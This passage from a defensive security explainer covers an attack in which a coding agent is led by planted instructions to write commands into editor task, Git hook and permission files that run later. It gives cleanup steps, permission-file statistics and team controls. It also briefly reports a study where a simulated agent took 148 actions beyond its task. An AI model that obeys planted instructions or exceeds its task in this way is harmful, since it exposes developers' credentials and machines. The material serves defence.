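3. Read the execution-sensitive files before reopening the projects, preferably in a plain text viewer. Opening the folder can start a task, opening a terminal runs the shell startup files, and even a routine Git command can start a program named in the repository's configuration.
4. Save a copy of anything suspicious, along with the agent's session log, and then remove it.
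5. If a planted command may have run, revoke the credentials it could reach and create new ones on a clean machine.
6. Tell everyone who received the file, so that they can check their own machines.

For the third step, the security company SentinelOne suggests looking for unexpected changes to Kiro's task, launch and settings files, and for tasks that start a shell or a download tool when the folder opens. Other files need different treatment:

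| File | How to check it | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Editor tasks, agent hooks and MCP configuration in a project | Compare with the last reviewed commit, and read any that Git doesn't track | Restore the reviewed version in every branch |
| Agent settings and MCP configuration in the home folder | Read each command and saved permission | Remove entries that nobody can explain |
| Git hooks and local Git configuration | Read them as text before running Git | Make a fresh clone |
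| Python virtual environment | Hard to check by eye | Delete and rebuild it |
| Shell startup files | Compare with a backup | Remove unknown lines |
| SSH login keys | Compare with the keys the developer uses | Remove unknown keys |
| CI workflows and build scripts | Read the commits that changed them | Revert the changes |

A file's modification date helps narrow the search but proves little. Switching branches can update the date on an old file, and a program running with the developer's privileges can backdate a new one. Replacing the repository with a fresh clone is often quicker than inspecting it, but the developer must first save any work that isn't on the server, and the clone will still include anything malicious that somebody committed.

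It can be hard to tell whether a planted command ran, because few machines record every program they start. If the task was set to run when the folder was opened, and the developer opened it, it is safest to assume that the command ran. It could then have read any cloud key, access token or SSH key that the developer could. It could also have installed something else, so removing the task isn't enough, and someone should examine the machine or reinstall its operating system. Any new credentials created on the machine before then could be stolen too.

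### What developers allow their agents to do

An attacker can do more with an agent that already has broad permissions. In January 2026, the security company UpGuard (2026) published a study of 18,470 Claude Code permission files from public GitHub repositories. Each file belonged to one project and listed the actions that Claude Code could take there without asking. UpGuard counted how many files contained each permission:

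| Standing permission | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Add changes to a Git commit | 32.6% |
| Search for files with the find command | 29.0% |
| Make a Git commit | 24.5% |
| Delete files | 22.2% |
| Contact any web address with curl | 21.3% |
| Push commits to a server | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Run any JavaScript program with Node.js | 14.4% |
| Start a shell with any command | 2.6% |

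Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule. The permissions to run Python, Node.js or a shell matter most for this flaw, because programs the agent starts this way bypass the check in the file-write tool. An agent with permission to commit and push could then send a planted file to colleagues before anyone had looked at it.

UpGuard thinks many of these rules come from Claude Code's own approval prompts. When a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to save a rule, which has to be broad enough to cover slightly different commands. A user who has approved several Python scripts may therefore end up allowing any Python script to run.

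The sample is biased because developers normally keep this file out of their repositories, and the study covers only people who published it, perhaps by oversight. It also leaves out anyone who never saved a permission. UpGuard sometimes describes its file counts as numbers of users, but one person can publish many files. The files also date from before auto mode became Claude Code's default.

A scholarly study by Kapner and colleagues found a much lower overall rate. Of 2,660 agent setups, 67 (2.5%) had settings that gave permission to run any shell command, or to use a program that can run others with almost no restriction. But most of the setups had no hooks or settings file. Among the 533 that had either, the share was 12.6%.

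UpGuard's figures for Python, Node.js and the shell can't simply be added, because one file may contain all three. The share of files with at least one of them must lie between the largest figure and the sum:

14.5% ≤ share ≤ 14.5% + 14.4% + 2.6% = 31.5%

The two studies' results are therefore closer than they look. The remaining gap could come from differences in the samples, since Kapner and colleagues mostly studied setups that people had published for others to use, while UpGuard studied personal settings.

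UpGuard and Kapner and colleagues disagree about the find command. UpGuard considers it dangerous because one of its options can start any other program. Kapner and colleagues originally counted it for the same reason, but then learned from Anthropic's documentation that a general approval for find doesn't cover that option or the one that deletes files, so they dropped 62 findings. The documentation dates from September, so UpGuard may have been right about the version current in January, but the 29.0% figure shouldn't count as evidence of risk today.

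### Narrower permissions

The most useful step is to limit where the agent can write. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a service that gives scientists coding agents for data processing. The agents can edit the user's workflow and data folders freely but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home folder, because such a write could change a shell startup file or the agent's own permissions. In a software project, the same policy would also need to require approval for writes to configuration folders inside the workspace, such as .vscode.

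For those folders, a rule that refuses the write is better than one that asks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people with no professional software background. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before supervising a simulated agent. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The agent then carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. This group blocked less overreach than people who set no rules and decided on each action individually. The tasks involved email and purchases rather than code, and developers may judge technical requests better. Even so, an "ask" rule protects a file only if the user refuses the write when asked.

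The rule must also be in the settings, not just in the project's written instructions to the agent. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and identified 870 security rules. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had an equivalent among Claude Code's built-in controls, depending on how strictly the study defined a match. Many of the others, such as a ban on committing secrets, depend on content that no permission rule inspects. A ban on editing .vscode is easier to enforce, because a permission rule can match the path. A developer who writes the ban only as an instruction is relying on the model to obey it, even when an attacker has planted an instruction to do otherwise.

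Users also need to be careful about which commands they approve. In Kiro's older permission system, AWS let users trust one exact command or add a wildcard, so that "npm *" approved everything the JavaScript package manager could do. AWS advised users to avoid broad wildcards. Even an exact install or build command is risky if the agent can edit package.json, so it is safer to approve such commands only inside a sandbox.

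Products can help by saving narrower approval rules. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven agents' source code, OpenCode uses a list of about 130 entries to decide how much of a command to remember. Permanently approving a Git commit allows later commits, but not every Git command. This is clearly better than allowing all of Git, but a commit can still run the project's Git hooks, so the agent mustn't be able to change them.

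Broad permissions are sometimes reasonable. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a social science study, includes settings that let Claude Code run shell commands and edit files without approval, but that also turn on the sandbox, block web access and deny edits to two shell startup files. The sandbox provides most of the protection, since shells read other startup files that the deny list doesn't name. Someone who copied the permissions without the sandbox would have very little protection.

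For unfamiliar projects, AWS recommends a separate user account or a container, with access only to the repositories and resources the work requires. A separate account has its own startup files, agent settings and keys, so a bad write there needn't affect the developer's main account. That protection is lost if the developer later opens the same project from the main account without checking it. AWS also recommends temporary credentials, which leave a thief less time to use them. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reserves the mode that skips ordinary prompts for disposable containers and virtual machines. It adds that a project's own settings can't turn this mode on, so a downloaded repository can't use them to skip those prompts.

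### Rules for a team

The most authoritative official guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance covers AI agents of every kind, so it doesn't list files to protect, but several recommendations apply directly to coding agents. The agencies recommend that organisations give each agent only the access its task requires and prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

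The agencies also warn about systems that check permissions only at start-up and then keep relying on them. Saved approvals in a coding agent can become outdated in the same way, so teams should review them regularly and delete any that nobody needs.

Their advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks is far from current practice. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half worked with confidential code, 38% with production systems and 32% with safety-critical ones. Only 53% restricted their agents' access. The participants were recruited through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so these shares may not hold for developers in general.

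The survey also gives a reason not to rely on individual care. In it, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%, not significantly lower than for everyone else. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear of more problems and approve more actions. A warning email about a new flaw is therefore unlikely to change much by itself.

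Administrator-managed settings are more dependable because they don't rely on each developer's attention. A team could use them to block writes to configuration folders and turn off modes that skip approval.

Code-owner review covers changes that reach the shared repository. On GitHub, a team lists the people responsible for particular paths in a file called CODEOWNERS, and GitHub requests their review when a proposed change touches those paths. GitHub blocks the merge only if the branch's rules require their approval. The list should cover editor and agent configuration, CI workflows, build scripts and the CODEOWNERS file itself, since anyone who can change that file without review can remove the other protections.

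This review happens before a merge, so it doesn't protect the developer whose agent wrote the file. It can also expose reviewers who download the branch and open it in an editor that already trusts the folder. Reviewers can avoid that risk by reading the configuration changes on GitHub's website first.

### Recording who wrote a file and what ran it

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. To investigate a planted file, a company needs records of which program wrote it and which program later ran its contents. For the Kiro flaw, these records would show Kiro changing the tasks file, then starting the command in that file when the folder next opened. Linux's audit system and Microsoft's Sysmon can both record file changes and new processes, along with the program responsible for each.

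When an agent is built into an editor, the operating system's records may attribute its writes to the same program as the developer's own edits. The agent's session log can distinguish them if it includes each tool call and its time. The agencies recommend keeping agents from writing to logs, which in practice means sending copies to a machine that the developer's account can't change. They also warn that agent logs are long and repetitive, and that tools may act outside the part of the system that an organisation monitors. The program that runs a planted task is often outside the monitored part.

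Most alerts will be false alarms. Developers change editor settings, switching branches rewrites configuration files, and some installers add Git hooks or lines to a shell startup file. If 200 developers each cause five harmless changes to watched files in a week, the security team has 1,000 alerts to read. Editors also constantly start other programs, so following SentinelOne's advice to watch for processes that Kiro starts would produce a very large number of alerts without filters.

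Scans of configuration files have the same problem. Kapner and colleagues tried a rule that looked for combinations of components that might send credentials over the network. It flagged six repositories, all of them false alarms. Five used a key normally, with the service that had issued it. The sixth was flagged because counting a model's tokens was mistaken for reading an access token.

A better alert fires only when an agent session changes a sensitive file, the change adds or alters a command, and a program outside the session then runs that command. An installer that adds a Git hook would usually fail the first condition, and a change to the editor's colours would fail the second. Some legitimate changes would still trigger the alert, such as a build task the developer asked for, and it would miss an attack if there were no session log. The alert also arrives after the command has started,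 so it can help limit the damage but can't replace a rule that blocks the write.
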